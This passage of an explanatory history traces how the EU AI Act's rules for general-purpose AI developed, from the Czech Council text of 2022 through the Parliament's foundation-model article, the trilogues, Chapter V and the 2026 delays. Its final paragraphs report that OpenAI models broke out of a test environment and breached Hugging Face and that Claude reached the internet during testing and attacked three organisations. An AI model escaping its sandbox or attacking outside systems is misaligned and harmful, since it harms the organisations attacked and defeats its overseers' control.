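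Bitkom also proposed that a supplier could exclude high-risk uses in general but allow a particular customer to pursue one if the customer agreed in writing to take over the supplier's duties. The supplier would have to provide all essential information. This would reduce the risk that exclusions cut companies with legitimate high-risk products off from general-purpose AI. But it would also make the customer responsible for training data that it had not collected and might never see, so much would depend on how authorities interpreted "essential".

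### Whether lobbying explains the deferral

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying in the EU, saw the deferral as a concession to large technology companies. It described a fierce campaign by these companies against including general-purpose AI in the Act in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). In *Byte by byte* (2023), it wrote that the Council had "pushed the hard questions" into the future after companies had tried to shift responsibility to "downstream deployers".

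The public statements of 2022 confirm that industry wanted this shift. They are weaker evidence that industry caused the deferral, because the Confederation and Bitkom both opposed leaving the matter to implementing acts. Both wanted either no section on general-purpose AI or duties that fell mainly on the deploying firm. The deferral still benefited developers while it lasted, since the firms that built high-risk products on their systems would have had no such delay.

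Similar wording also suggests that the critics shared drafts or copied from each other. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft told the Czech presidency in an open letter that general-purpose AI did not need "a specific section" in the Act. The sentence PYMNTS quotes is almost identical to one in the Czech annex, though PYMNTS may have meant the Confederation's letter, which companies also signed. The annex and the US non-paper also use very similar sentences to object that the French rules lack "a risk-based justification". These similarities do not show who wrote the wording first or whether it persuaded the presidency. The October changes are closer to Belgium's comments than to anything the industry groups had asked for.

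## How ChatGPT and the Parliament's rules overtook the Czech approach, 2023 to 2026

The member states' ambassadors settled the Council's text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and on 6 December the ministers adopted the text unchanged. Article 4b would have covered ChatGPT, since answering questions was one of the functions in the Council's definition of general-purpose AI and customers could use the system for hiring or marking exams. But the text left the Commission to decide later what OpenAI would have to do.

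Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, wrote that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The Council had already finished its text, but the Parliament had not yet settled its position and could still react.

The Parliament first considered extending the list of high-risk uses. In February 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led its work on the Act, proposed adding systems that generate complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. He had a point, because generating text is a function with many uses, and the same chatbot can write a birthday speech or a rejection letter.

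Within about two months, the leading members working on the Act moved from adding an entry to the list to regulating the underlying models. In April, Benifei, Tudorache and other members wrote in an open letter that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected, and they promised rules in the Act for powerful general-purpose AI.

### The Parliament's rules for foundation models

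The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Gstrein and colleagues call it the first draft of the Act to take full account of the developments in general-purpose AI. Its new Article 28b dealt with foundation models, meaning models that developers train on broad data at scale and that others can adapt to many tasks. Before putting such a model on the market, the provider would have to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
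- use only datasets whose sources and possible biases it has examined;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- reduce the model's use of energy and other resources;
- write technical documentation and instructions that let downstream companies meet their own duties;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in the EU database.

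Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

| | Council, Article 4b (2022) | Parliament, Article 28b (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What the article regulates | General-purpose AI systems | Foundation models, whether sold alone or inside a product |
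| What triggers the duties | The system "may be used" as a high-risk system or in one | The provider markets the model or puts it into service |
| When the main duties start | 36 months after the Act enters into force, if the Commission's implementing act applies by then | With most of the Act, 24 months after it enters into force |
| Who fills in the detail | The Commission, subject to a vote by member states | Parliament and Council in the Act itself, then standards bodies |

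The Parliament's article had no exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses, and it covered open-source models too. A late or missing Commission act could not have delayed it. It also dealt with the bias problem in the job-screening example, because the developer would have had to examine its training data before any toolmaker was involved. According to Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, cited by Gstrein and colleagues, the Parliament wanted this because developers could address problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application.

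In 2022 industry had objected to the Council's text on the grounds that a developer cannot foresee how customers will use its model. This objection applied more strongly to Article 28b. Article 4b confined the question to the Act's list of high-risk uses, whereas a provider under Article 28b would also have had to look for foreseeable risks to democracy and the environment, with no such list to limit the search. Much of the detail was also missing. There was no agreed measure of "interpretability", for instance, so a company could have known its duties years in advance without knowing how much testing would satisfy them.

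### The trilogues

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile the two texts. In November, France, Germany and Italy made this harder with a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would follow mandatory codes of conduct and publish model cards describing each model's abilities and limits, but would face no penalties at first.

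All three governments had supported the Council's 2022 position, which would eventually have imposed binding requirements, backed by fines, on companies selling pre-trained models. In their paper, they therefore asked for weaker rules than they had already accepted, at least for developers of such models. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain among the governments that challenged the Parliament's position.

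On 28 November the presidency set out a possible compromise for the ambassadors in a Council of the EU note (document 16097/23) that compared the two articles directly. The presidency thought the two approaches covered "different parts of the AI value chain" but had the same aims, so it proposed combining them.

For models, the draft largely followed the Parliament in writing duties into the Act, but it included fewer of them. All providers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream companies, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Providers of the most capable models would also have to assess wider risks. A company could show compliance by following a code of practice, which partly met the French, German and Italian request.

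Ten days before the final deal, the draft still applied the Czech approach to general-purpose AI systems. Under a provisional "Article Z", the Commission would "specify and adapt" the high-risk requirements for these systems through implementing acts. The 18-month deadline was in square brackets to mark it as unsettled. The trigger was narrower than in 2022, however, because the adapted requirements would apply only if customers could use the system directly for at least one high-risk purpose. A provider whose system was a component in someone else's high-risk product would have to supply information.

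The draft was also stricter about exclusions than the Czech Article 4c. A footnote to Article Z proposed that a provider who ruled out high-risk uses should also use technical means to prevent them, such as by making the system refuse certain prompts. This would have answered the complaint that a developer could avoid its duties with one sentence in the manual, although customers could easily get around a refusal filter for hiring if they could describe the task differently.

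The presidency was less sure that it could keep implementing acts, which had given governments their "final say" in 2022. It told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts but might have to accept delegated acts, which the Parliament can block, in some of the six disputed cases. It asked the ambassadors which cases mattered most to them.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. According to European Sources Online, the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June and published it on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

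### Chapter V of the final Act

The final Act gives general-purpose AI models their own chapter, Articles 51 to 56. It drops the term "foundation model" and defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream systems. A general-purpose AI system is one based on such a model. ChatGPT, for example, would be a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model.

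Article 53 applies to every general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The provider must:

1. keep technical documentation for the authorities;
2. give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act;
3. have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The list is shorter than Article 28b's, and most providers do not have to reduce risks to fundamental rights, reach any level of performance or set up a quality management system.

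Providers of the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, have additional duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European Commission's examples of systemic risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and help with chemical or biological weapons.

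Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The November draft had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so the draft presumption would not have covered the best-known model of 2023. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, taking into account factors such as its number of business users.

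Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but an authority can apply it before anyone knows how customers will use the model. The Council's 2022 test depended on whether a system could be put to high-risk uses, and almost every general-purpose system can. The final Act classifies models by capability and leaves classification by use to the rules on finished systems.

In the job-screening example, the developer must give the toolmaker information about the model's capabilities, limits and training data, unless the model is open source and poses no systemic risk. From December 2027, the toolmaker must ensure that the finished product meets all the high-risk requirements, but Article 53 does not require the developer to test its data for bias against job applicants.

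### What remained of the Czech design

The final Act keeps the duty to inform downstream companies and makes it more precise. The Czech text had let the Commission decide whether to specify the information, but Annex XII of the final Act lists the minimum, including the type and origin of the training data. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, describes the annex as documentation for downstream providers that integrate the model. The final Act does not include the Czech exemption for small and medium-sized developers, so they have the duty too.

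The final Act kept implementing acts, but in a much smaller role. Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to adopt common rules through an implementing act if no code of practice was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, found the code inadequate. Member states would vote on the act under the examination procedure, as they would have under Article 4b. But unlike the high-risk requirements under Article 4b, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply even if the Commission never uses this power.

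National governments also have less control than in 2022. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. It updates the compute threshold through delegated acts, whereas the November draft provided for implementing acts. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed that step because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses a code by taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives.

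A version of the exclusion clause appears in Article 25, which covers companies that turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one. That company becomes the provider, much as in Slovenia's 2021 text, and the original provider must help it. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

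This clause is in one way more lenient than the Czech Article 4c, because it has no good-faith test and no exception for a provider that has reason to expect misuse. But it matters less, because it does not remove the separate duties for models in Chapter V. Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and assistance the suppliers will provide. The Czech Confederation of Industry had suggested something similar in 2022, but only for developers that had agreed to a high-risk use.

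The Act does not include the central element of Article 4b, a general power for the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems. The only counterpart to Article Z is a rule in Article 75 of the 2024 text, under which national authorities cooperate with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system usable for a high-risk purpose breaks the Act.

### The rules in force, and the delay of 2026

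The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Despite the delay, the Act's duties for general-purpose AI still applied from 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

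The Czech timetable would have been slower. If its 18 months had run from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, the Commission's deadline would have been 1 February 2026, six months after the actual duties began. Article 4b would have applied only from 1 August 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because a law based on the Council's text might have passed sooner or later than the Act did.

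An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements for finished systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union said the main reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

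The order the Council planned in 2022 has therefore been reversed. Under that plan, a toolmaker would have had to meet the high-risk requirements while the model's developer might still have been waiting for an implementing act. Now the developer already has duties, while the toolmaker's have been postponed. The reasons for the delay also bear on the Czech argument about timing. Detailed rules did arrive late, as critics of Article 4b had feared, but Parliament and Council had to pass a new law to postpone the requirements. Under Article 4b, a delay in the Commission's implementing act could have postponed them without a vote.

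Jan Kavalírek, then the Czech government's envoy for AI, played a part in this delay. He presented a proposal for postponement to the Council on 6 June 2025 and gradually won over other governments, according to Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*. Sedlák credits the Czech Republic with much of the result, but the article relies heavily on Kavalírek's own account, so it is weak evidence of how much the Czech effort mattered compared with the missing standards. It does not mention Bartoš, who had left the government about eight months before the proposal. A brief news search found no statement by Bartoš on AI rules from 2023 onwards, though he may well have made some.

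The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

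They followed two incidents of a kind that legislators in 2022 had hardly considered. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Article 4b would have fitted such cases poorly even with an implementing act in force, because its requirements concerned possible high-risk uses such as hiring or border control, whereas Article 55 covers systemic risks whatever the use.

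In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
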